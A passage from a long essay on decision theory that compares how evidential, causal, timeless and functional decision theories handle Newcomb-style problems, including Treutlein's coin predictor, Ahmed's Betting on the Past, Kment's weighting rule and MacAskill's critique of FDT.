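Treutlein also asks about an ordinary Newcomb problem in which the Predictor made its forecast ten years ago and you have since studied with one of the teachers. He thinks you should feel as free as if the forecast were ten minutes old, since the Predictor will have taken the lessons into account. The commenter agrees if the Predictor foresaw the lessons, but argues that if it only worked out what you would have done in the traditional problem ten years ago, your present decision no longer bears on the forecast and you should take both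 boxes.

### Choosing where to be created

Another commenter thinks that a proof-based version of UDT would take one box even without a simulation. Such an agent looks for proofs of what follows from each of its possible outputs, then picks the output with the best proven result. It can prove from the description of the problem that if it takes one box, the million is there, without having to prove that the coin landed heads. But if it cares equally about everyone the Predictor might have made, it will be indifferent, because half of them win whatever it does.

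Treutlein asks whether a similar proof would show that people who don't smoke lack the smoking lesion. The commenter won't answer until someone restates that problem with a Predictor in it. Treutlein replies that he had been trying to do this, and guesses that the smoking lesion will stop being an argument against EDT once it is stated precisely.

A third commenter explains how the choice could matter without affecting the coin. An agent that takes one box can't be in the tails world, because the Predictor would have put someone else there. The agent's choice therefore determines which of the two worlds it lives in.

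Suppose the Predictor has a library of programs. On heads, it installs a program that takes one box, and on tails, a program that takes both. If your program outputs "one box", the Predictor will install it only on heads, and everyone who runs it will get $1,000,000. If it outputs "both boxes", the Predictor will install it only on tails, and everyone who runs it will get $1,000. The average over everyone the Predictor might make is $500,500 either way, because the output affects who gets the program but not how often the coin lands heads.

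To stock such a library, the Predictor has to know what each program will output. So the coin version contains a prediction made before the toss, and the computation node should have an arrow to where the program is installed. My table for H and T left out that arrow. Treutlein's claim that TDT recommends two-boxing therefore needs the extra assumption that selecting a program for its output doesn't count as predicting it. He designed the problem to remove doubt about how the cause acts, but some doubt remains because he leaves the Predictor's method open.

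The library also suggests an answer to his question about smoking. Nobody looked up what a computation would output before pairing it with the lesion, so the output doesn't settle who has the lesion.

Treutlein suspects that a UDT agent that reasons about where it will exist would behave like an EDT agent that doesn't update. He would welcome this, because EDT looks easier to formalize. But he notes that such an agent might also take the worse action in the cosmic-ray example, since agents that take the better one exist only where rays have struck. Defenders of TDT had counted that example in its favor.

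### Whether the creatures have a choice

*No, EDT did not get it right all along* (2022) rejects both versions as decision problems, because the description of the problem already determines what you will do if the Predictor made you a one-boxer and what you will do if it made you a two-boxer. It makes sense to ask which decision procedure you would like to be running in Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor responds to the procedure, but not in Treutlein's problem, where the coin has already picked it.

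Treutlein anticipated part of this objection. He points out that physics determines everyone's choices, including those of people facing an ordinary Newcomb problem, and that knowing this doesn't help anyone decide. Even an agent that knew all its own source code would have to treat its output as uncertain while comparing its options. He concedes that an onlooker would see only a Predictor forcing people to pick one option or the other.

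A commenter on the 2022 post argues that the creatures are in a worse position than ordinary deterministic agents. A good argument may change what an ordinary deterministic agent does, because the argument is one of the causes of its action. The Predictor's creatures will ignore any advice that conflicts with the coin's result, so it is pointless to ask which decision theory would serve them best.

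The strength of this objection depends on how the Predictor made the creatures. *Time's arrow > decision theory* describes free will as the process of considering several alternatives and picking the one that best meets some internal standard. The process can be deterministic, and the rejected alternatives never happen. A creature who runs CDT goes through this process, even though the Predictor chose her way of reasoning. She compares the boxes, notices the extra thousand, and takes both for that reason. A creature with a fixed rule added to her brain doesn't choose in this sense, since the rule will produce the same movement whatever she concludes.

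The 2022 post's argument is therefore good against the fixed rule but weaker against an installed decision theory. It would also rule out an example that defenders of TDT rely on. In Louie's population, the gene determines who runs E and who runs X, and the outputs of E and X are given in the story. If that were enough to show that nobody has a choice, Yudkowsky couldn't use Louie to explain why people should chew gum.

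### Betting on the past

If physics fixes every choice, as Treutlein says, there should be similar problems without a coin or a Predictor. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes one called Betting on the Past. You must take one of two bets on a proposition *P*, which says that the world was once in a state that would lead you to take Bet 2 today. The payoffs are

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
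|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suppose you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine what you do. If you take Bet 2, *P* is true and you win $1. If you take Bet 1, *P* is false and you lose $1. A follower of EDT takes Bet 2.

A follower of CDT reasons that she can't affect the past, so *P* has the same probability *p* whichever bet she evaluates. Then

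Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

and Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of *p*. She takes the bet that she is sure to lose. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), Ahmed concludes that CDT "stands refuted".

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that *P*, as worded, may amount to little more than the claim that you will take Bet 2, and not by chance. You control whether that is true, so a follower of CDT can take Bet 2 as well. He also asks how anyone would settle the bet. If the bookmaker only checks which bet you took, your winnings depend on your act and not on the distant past.

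Schwarz prefers a version without a bookmaker. In it, you strongly want a hypothesis about the world 10,000 years ago to be true. That hypothesis and the laws of nature together entail that you will lower your hand, but you would slightly enjoy raising it. It seems to him that this is like Newcomb's problem and that raising your hand is the better choice. Ahmed's more careful statement of the problem also makes *P* a claim about the state of the world at a past time, so the dispute doesn't depend only on the wording.

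Elga (2021) makes the resemblance exact in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Let *D* be the proposition that some particular deterministic laws hold, and let *H* be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with *D*, entails that you raise your hand now. If the truth of *H* is worth $1,000,000 to you and keeping your hand down is worth $1,000, your payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers therefore seem committed to keeping their hands down.

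But Elga shows that this commits them to something worse. Suppose that raising your hand now means endorsing *D*, keeping it down means denying *D*, and you want only to be right. If your evidence favors *D*, you should surely raise your hand. Write P_R for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise it and P_N for those on the supposition that you don't. Someone who would keep her hand down in the first case, however large the prize for *H*, must accept the middle step of

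P_R(*D*) ≤ P_R(*H*) ≤ P_N(*H*) ≤ P_N(not *D*)

The outer steps follow from the definition of *H*. If *D* is true and you raise your hand, *H* is true, and if *H* is true and you don't raise your hand, *D* is false. So endorsing *D* is no more likely to be right than denying it, however good your evidence for *D*. As Schwarz puts it in *Decision-making under determinism*, the underlying difficulty is that nobody can vary the choice while holding fixed both the past and deterministic laws.

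Some defenders of CDT accept Bet 1 because they won't give up two-boxing. Fusco defends CDT against Ahmed and Elga in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, partly by treating the laws as predictors. Others say that a person who is certain of determinism can't see herself as free in such a case, so it isn't a genuine decision. McNamara thinks she can. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, he blames the usual reading of "if I were to take Bet 1", which holds the past fixed and lets the laws differ. He thinks what we hold fixed should vary with the context.

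### What a follower of TDT would bet

Yudkowsky's paper came out before Ahmed's book, so I derived the answer under TDT myself. Let *C* be the output of your computation. At noon yesterday, the universe contained your brain and everything that would influence it by today. Whether the universe was then in a state that leads to Bet 2 depends on *C*.

The two calculators show why a fact about yesterday can depend on an output. Suppose that at noon yesterday the machine on Neptune was in a state that would make it display 669,186. This fact about yesterday is true partly because 678 × 987 is 669,186. We should therefore draw an arrow from *C* to *P*. If your computation outputs "Bet 2", *P* is true and you win $1, but if it outputs "Bet 1", *P* is false and you lose $1. A follower of TDT takes Bet 2, as a follower of EDT does.

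*Can you control the past?* describes this sort of dependence as a way to "control" past events without causing them. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two deterministic copies of the same software.

If we leave the library aside, the same follower of TDT can take both boxes in Treutlein's coin version, because "heads" describes only how a coin landed, whereas *P* describes where the past leads. If the Predictor had instead promised the million to anyone whose coin toss had led to one-boxing, the payment would depend on the computation's output, and she would take one box. Yet everyone in the problem knows that the coin led to one-boxing exactly when it landed heads, so she chooses differently under two conditions that pick out the same people.

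Schwarz's version raises the same difficulty. Suppose the hypothesis you care about is that the world was once in one of a long list of particle arrangements, and the list doesn't mention your hand. If somebody compiled the list by working out where each arrangement would lead, they predicted what you would do, and under TDT you should lower your hand. If you simply happen to like those arrangements, nobody predicted you, and the most natural diagram has no arrow from your computation to whether the hypothesis is true. Under TDT you should then raise your hand.

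### Letting determinism choose the theory

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, draws a different lesson from Ahmed's bets. He thinks we should hold fixed every fact that our decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. He shows that if you are certain they determine what you do, you should follow EDT. If you are certain they don't, you should follow CDT. If you are unsure, you should take a weighted average,

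U(*a*) = *w* · EDT(*a*) + (1 − *w*) · CDT(*a*)

where EDT(*a*) and CDT(*a*) are the values of the act under each theory, on the relevant assumption about determinism. The weight *w* is your probability that those facts determine your choice, given that they allow *a*.

On this view, Bet 2 is right for anyone who is certain of determinism, and so is taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Kment accepts that he must restrict the dominance principle. He takes no side on whether people are free when the past determines what they do.

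It takes very little belief in determinism to change the answer in Newcomb's problem. Let *d* be your probability that the past and the laws determine your choice, and suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. The facts allow one-boxing in all the undetermined cases and half of the determined ones, so *w* = *d*/(2 − *d*), and the same holds for two-boxing. With the 99% Predictor, and the same accuracy whether or not determinism is true, one-boxing is better if

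*w* × $979,000 > (1 − *w*) × $1,000

which holds when *d* is above about 0.2%. Hardly anyone is that sure that physics leaves their choices open.

In the chewing gum problem, the same calculation uses 61.1 points against chewing and 6.5 points in favor, so it implies that someone should give up gum if she thinks determinism is more than about 17.5% likely. This is hard to accept, because she would have to stop chewing if a physics lecture convinced her that the laws are deterministic, even though she had learned nothing new about saliva or abscesses. A follower of TDT would have no such reason to stop, because she asks whether the gene depends on her computation, and the lecture doesn't bear on that.

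Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) stays closer to CDT. On their view, an agent should ignore any outcome she knows would require a broken law of nature, then do the causal calculation with the remaining outcomes. In Betting on the Past, this removes the $10 win and the $10 loss. Bet 2 then gains $1 and Bet 1 loses $1, so she takes Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, she doesn't know which outcomes would break a law, so she ignores none and takes both boxes.

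However, their rule doesn't recommend chewing gum when the causal link is perfect. If Louie knows that his gene and the laws of nature determine what he does, he must ignore the possibilities that he has the gene but avoids gum, or that he lacks it but chews. That leaves an 89% chance of death if he chews and 11% if he doesn't, so he gives up gum.

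## Which computation is yours, and what counts as depending on it

Andy's case is easy because the experimenters copy his mind, so the copy has to do what he does. Hardly any real forecast involves such a copy. Poker players and pollsters, for example, predict people's decisions without one. If only exact copies count as depending on a person's computation, followers of TDT will almost never act differently from followers of CDT. But genes will count too if the test is merely whether something reliably matches a person's decisions. A follower of TDT therefore needs a rule that includes ordinary forecasts and leaves out genes.

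### Predictions without an exact copy

Yudkowsky begins with a case in which the real Andy will choose in a room with green walls, and the Predictor simulates him a million times in rooms of other colors. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the Predictor can be 99.9% confident that the real one will too. Strictly speaking, an Andy who sees blue walls runs a different computation from an Andy who sees green ones, just as 678 × 987 is a different calculation from 678 × 978. Yudkowsky treats them as the same because the wall color has no bearing on which boxes to take. Treating them as the same would fail if Andy knew that only the real room was green, because he could then take both boxes there and one box in every other room.

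The Predictor might also reach Andy's answer by a shorter route. Someone who has narrowed the calculators' product, 678 × 987, down to 669,186 or 669,168 can choose between them by multiplying the last digits. Since 8 × 7 = 56, the product ends in 6, so 669,186 is right. If a shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own reasoning, Yudkowsky uses one computation node for both.

Most forecasts come with no such proof. Suppose the Predictor uses an approximate model of Andy and is right 999 times in 1,000. One node can't represent both Andy and the model, because they may disagree. Two unconnected nodes would treat them as independent, yet an onlooker who sees Andy take one box should infer that box B is probably full. So Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, with probabilities attached. The arrow points this way because altering Andy's computation would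 lead the Predictor to change its model, while altering the model would do nothing to Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", and says he would have to give up the arrow if it led people to imagine worlds they could see were inconsistent.

Yudkowsky notes that mathematicians already use methods with known error rates to find out fixed facts. In the Rabin–Miller test, a number that isn't prime passes each randomly chosen trial with a probability of at most one in four, so it has less than one chance in a million of passing ten. But that error rate comes from the random choice of trials, and a model of Andy need not involve any random choice. The 99.9% comes from the Predictor's record, which compares people who took one box with *other* people who took both. TDT depends on what the model would have forecast for Andy if his reasoning had come out differently, which nobody has observed.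 A gene could match people's choices just as often. If a high match rate alone justified an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast, it would also justify one from his computation to his genes.

### Nationality and other clues

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a Predictor usually doesn't need to run or represent your computation. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, it might only check where you are from. It might also go by your past behavior, or paint the transparent box your favorite color, knowing you would struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these links as mere correlations and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on the Predictor's method.

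The nationality example is weaker than it looks, because EDT favors one-boxing only for people who don't know which group they belong to. Suppose 90% of Scots take one box, 90% of the English take both, and the Predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person. It is right 90% of the time. But a Scot who knows all this is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and an English person is choosing between nothing and $1,000, so both should take both boxes, even under EDT. As a commenter on the critique puts it, an Englishman "has no hope of walking away with the $1M". It would be odd for people not to know their nationality, but they normally don't know which of the relevant genes they carry.

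Whether a prediction based on past behavior resembles a simulation depends on the behavior. If you faced the same boxes last year and reasoned about them in the same way, your choice then was close to an earlier run of the computation you are running now. A Predictor who relies on that choice is using something like a simulation, while one who relies on whether you return your library books is not.

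Abram Demski, whose comments on a draft appear below the critique, doubts that a follower of FDT should want to one-box against such weak methods. He also suggests that your decision could matter a little even if the Predictor goes by nationality. Say you are Scottish, you take both boxes partly because of a fairy tale you read as a child, and 10% of Scots read the same tale. If you decided differently, they might too. The share of Scots who one-box would then rise by up to ten percentage points, though this may not be enough to change the prediction.

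MacAskill anticipates the claim that a forecast can depend on your decision in some such way. He answers that nobody can check it until Yudkowsky and Soares say what dependence is, which makes FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski replies that CDT is in the same position, since it also takes a diagram as given. He thinks a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally independent. This is a fair point about how agents learn diagrams, but it is less clear how to test the arrow from a computation to a forecast than the arrow from gum to abscesses, which doctors can test with a clinical trial.

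### Four predictors who are right 90% of the time

The Predictor's accuracy is different from how much its forecast depends on your computation. Let *t* be the probability that the forecast follows your reasoning, so that a different output from your computation would have led to a different forecast. With probability 1 − *t*, the forecast would have been the same whatever your computation's output. Under TDT, one-boxing is then better by *t* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, as in the mixture of Treutlein's coin and simulation. This is positive when *t* is above 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the Predictor's accuracy, and if the Predictor is right 90% of the time, *t* could be anything from zero to 90%.

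Consider four ways to reach that accuracy:

- **A full simulation.** The Predictor runs your computation. The simulation crashes 20% of the time, and the Predictor then tosses a coin. So *t* is 80%.
- **A rough model.** The Predictor talks to you for an hour. Half the time, it works out how you will weigh the arguments. The other half, it goes by your age and profession and is right 80% of the time. So *t* is 50%.
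- **A survey.** The Predictor never meets you. It surveyed 100 people with your background who had faced the boxes, and it expects you to do what most of them did. You don't know the result, but 90 of them made the same choice. Ten of the 100 run the same computation as you. A different output would change at most ten choices and leave the majority as it was, so *t* is zero.
- **A gene test.** The Predictor reads Oesterheld's two-boxing gene, which your computation's output doesn't affect, so *t* is zero.

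If you have no other evidence about yourself, the three theories recommend the following:

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | one box, by $799,000 | both, by $1,000 | one box, by $799,000 |
| Rough model | one box, by $799,000 | both, by $1,000 | one box, by $499,000 |
| Survey | one box, by $799,000 | both, by $1,000 | both, by $1,000 |
| Gene test | one box, by $799,000 | both, by $1,000 | both, by $1,000 |

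If more than 40 of the 90 people in the survey's majority ran your computation, a different output would reverse that majority. Under TDT, you should therefore take one box if you think there is more than a 0.1% chance that so many of them did. The gene test has a similar exception if the Predictor picked the gene because of what people like you decide.

An experimenter could measure *t* by assigning people decision theories at random, as Greene proposes, and checking how often the forecasts change with the theory. The simulator's forecasts would usually change, the interviewer's would change about half the time, and the gene test's would stay the same.

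In the survey case, the forecast stays the same if she changes only your theory, but it might change if, before the survey, she changes the theory of everyone who reasons as you do. The second experiment is the relevant one for TDT, which supposes a different output wherever your computation runs. But to carry out that experiment, she would already have to know who runs your computation.

The experiment is also only a stand-in for the counterfactual used in TDT. It gives people a different computation, whereas a follower of TDT supposes that her own computation gives a different output.

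### The shift from statistics to prediction

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes a sharp distinction where no sharp difference exists. Suppose a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that the money appears only because an agent examines the condition, sees that it will lead to one-boxing, and fills the box. FDT presumably recommends taking only one. MacAskill asks why an agent's involvement should matter so much, and what FDT recommends if the agent barely understands what it is doing.

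Commenters reply that the best act can switch suddenly under any theory, as it did with Treutlein's coin and simulation. Here, a clerk could hand out the money by checking people's conditions against a list without knowing what the list is for. As with the list of particle arrangements, the switch depends on whether the list's author worked out how people would choose, not on the agent's sophistication.

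MacAskill's other series of cases is harder, because the condition itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a Predictor, and nobody has a rule for finding *t* along the way. With a million dollars in the box, this hardly matters, because one-boxing is better once *t* passes 0.1%. It matters more in the version in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), where the larger prize is only $2,000. TDT then favors one-boxing only if *t* is above 50%, so a follower of TDT who met the interviewer would be indifferent. EDT still favors one-boxing, by $1,800 to $1,200.

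*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts the sudden switches and tries to avoid the question of what dependence is. Its agent starts with CDT's answer, then looks elsewhere for a process it can match to its own decision process, using a dictionary that translates the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. It acts on a match if doing so has a higher expected value, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. To check a match, it can compare code, search for inputs on which the two processes disagree, or run randomized trials. It would accept a match with a gene only if it saw the gene change with the decision, so it takes both boxes in the gene test.

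This agent also takes both boxes against a Predictor who bases the prediction on nationality, and usually against a shrewd human with good instincts. It takes one box against a Predictor who actually simulates it. An even cleverer agent, which can tell when it is inside the simulation, takes one box there and both boxes outside, so it leaves with $1,001,000.

The verdict on the shrewd human doesn't seem to follow from the agent's own rule. With the usual payoffs, the agent should take one box if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the match is real. The article grants that this person's forecast has a real connection to the agent's decision. An agent that takes both boxes in this case will usually leave with $1,000.

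*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defense of FDT, takes the simpler view that a Predictor is reliable because it has an accurate model of your decision procedure, just as you need to know that a calculator adds to predict its answer to 34 + 42. That is plausible for a Predictor who is almost never wrong about all sorts of people, but a Predictor could be right 90% of the time without such a model, as the gene test illustrates.

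### Being the copy

The same defense has another argument, which works only for simulations and concerns Bomb, a case from MacAskill's critique. You must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. Long ago, a Predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion simulated you, and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. It left you a note that it had predicted Right. MacAskill objects that FDT recommends Left, because if your computation output "Left", the Predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

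One reply, from the 2025 defense, is that you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking Left burns nobody and saves the real person $100. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* makes the stronger claim that if your algorithm runs in many places, there is no additional fact about which instance is really you.

A commenter on the 2025 defense asks what happens if the Predictor deduced your choice by studying your brain, without simulating you. FDT would still seem to recommend Left, but you would have no particular reason to suspect you were a simulation. That possibility therefore can't explain why a forecast made by a shortcut or rough model should count as depending on your computation. Yudkowsky's argument about consistency applies to a shortcut that provably gives your answer, but not to the interviewer.

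### A calculator with the wrong sign

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. The machine is calculating the negative of each answer if the sign means "negative" in that country, but doing the same calculations as ours if it means "positive". Nothing inside the machine determines which of these it is doing. He concludes that whether a Predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore what FDT tells you to do, depends on how we interpret the Predictor's symbols.

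One commenter replies that a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" is as good as one that outputs "two boxes". *Pragmatic FDT* uses its dictionary to make the same reply. For 678 × 987, the foreign calculator shows −669,186. If the product were 669,168, it would show −669,168, whatever people there mean by the minus sign. Similarly, a simulation's physical state determines what goes into box B, and that state varies with your computation's output under either interpretation. FDT requires this dependence, but the two systems don't have to count as running the same algorithm.

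The objection is stronger if we can use any dictionary, because we could then match the states of almost any complicated system to the steps of almost any calculation. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to match your decision procedure, so that supposing the procedure had a different output means supposing the economy was different too.

*Pragmatic FDT* answers that nobody has found a match with the economy that an agent could use. We can explain why such matches are useless. After you have taken one box, someone could write a dictionary that translates last year's share prices into your reasoning. But she would need to know your reasoning to write it, and she couldn't use it to work out what the prices would have been if you had taken both boxes. A working simulation of your reasoning would have done something different if your reasoning had been different. Requiring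 this of a match excludes those invented after the fact, but it relies on judgments about what physical systems would have done in other circumstances, and followers of CDT rely on such judgments too.

Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must leave out the economy. He adds that people who think suffering depends on which computations a brain performs already need facts about computation, so FDT isn't alone in needing them. A commenter on the 2025 defense suggests instead that dependence exists in our map of the world and not in the world itself. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a computation node represents somebody's ignorance. It also means two people with different information can draw different arrows without either making a mistake.

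### What to suppose about the function

Even if we know which systems run your computation, we still have to decide what to suppose about it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz takes someone who follows FDT to consider what would happen if FDT itself recommended a certain act. That recommendation would affect everyone who ever followed FDT in the same situation. His example is a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed.

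Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a life with children 2, and never existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same output, and suppose that if it didn't, his father would have had children either way. The output "have children" has an expected value of 2 and the output "don't" has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*), so FDT recommends children if *q* is above 80%. A follower of CDT compares 10 with 2 and stays childless.

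Schwarz thinks this counts against FDT. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts the conclusion and says that successful agents would have the children. A defender could also question *q*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the function starts from the agent's beliefs and diagram, and a father's beliefs and diagram would differ from his son's. Whether those differences matter is the same kind of question as the one about the color of the walls, but the answer here is much less obvious.

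Schwarz also raises more technical objections. Someone who is certain of basic arithmetic but supposes that a function has an output it doesn't have holds contradictory beliefs, so her probabilities no longer obey the standard rules. Schwarz also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify what to hold fixed under such a supposition. For example, they don't say whether FDT would still have recommended chewing gum if it had recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If it wouldn't have, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of its benefits in another.

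He asks why they don't use an ordinary supposition instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". That supposition is false of some people but not impossible. It resembles Louie's option of intervening on which computation he runs, which also led him to chew gum. Imagining that you had been that kind of agent when the Predictor studied you changes the forecast but not the genes you were born with.

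Defenders of TDT want you to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent who happens to run the same computation as you, even if neither of you is a copy of the other. The ordinary supposition doesn't give this result. If *you* had been a different kind of agent, she would still have been the kind she is, so you have no reason to cooperate. To make her choice vary with yours, you have to suppose that the shared computation had a different output, which is impossible.

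### A study as a simulation

The restriction would be pointless if supposing an output were the same as learning about yourself. Oesterheld had this worry about the commenter's proposal to treat a study of people with the two-boxing gene as a simulation.

Yudkowsky's own paper encourages a somewhat broad reading of what counts as the same computation. Mary and Norman both carry the gum gene. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. Yudkowsky treats these different questions as one computation because we could replace either name with "I". He also describes Louie as deciding for everyone similar enough that "the outputs of our decision algorithms correlate". If correlation is enough, well-informed people in a gum study could be running your computation.

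Louie could accept this and still chew gum, because a different output from X would change the study's findings but not his genes. Under TDT, a study matters in the same way as a simulation only if somebody uses its findings, for example to decide what to put in the box.

The commenter gave Oesterheld a similar answer. TDT and EDT agree whenever the evidence concerns the unknown output of your decision. They disagree when an act is a sign that you are on the winning side, but being on that side consists in something other than that output, such as having a gene.

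Another commenter says the difficulty is choosing a reference class, the group whose results you take as a guide to your own. It could be everyone who took one box, or only those who did so reluctantly because of EDT. If the group consisted of molecule-for-molecule copies of you, the commenter says, you should do what made most of them win. But exact copies in identical situations all do the same thing, so you can't learn from their results how the other choice would have turned out. A study comparing two acts must include people who decided differently, some of whom must have differed from you in their reasoning or circumstances. EDT can use that comparison as it stands, but to apply TDT you need to know what would happen if one computation had each of two outputs, which you can't observe in a survey.

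One way to fill the gap is to ask what you would expect if you learned that your algorithm takes one box. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into a version of EDT that doesn't update on observations. Learning that your algorithm refuses to smoke, for instance, would be good news about the smoking lesion. He argues that counting only the news about *other algorithms* doesn't help. If some program checks you for the lesion and harms your health when it finds one, a decision not to smoke is still good news about what the program will output.

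His argument works if "your algorithm" means "whichever algorithm I have", but not if it names a particular computation, such as Louie's X. The output of X is no evidence about who has a lesion, so the program that checks for lesions raises no new problem. But if X outputs "one box", a rough model of X is more likely to do the same, because both respond to many of the same arguments. So conditioning on the outputs of named computations could let rough models count as depending on X while still excluding genes.

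This needs probabilities for the results of calculations that nobody has finished. Logical induction is a method for assigning them, but Demski reports that it has so far yielded only an evidential kind of supposition about logic, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general. A problem arises when M is simple enough for you to run yourself. Once you know what M outputs, supposing a different output for X no longer changes your opinion about what is in box B, so you take both boxes. A Predictor who foresees this leaves box B empty. Demski acknowledges that simple formal versions of FDT fail in this kind of problem, so an agent that can work out the forecast may lose the million dollars as a result.
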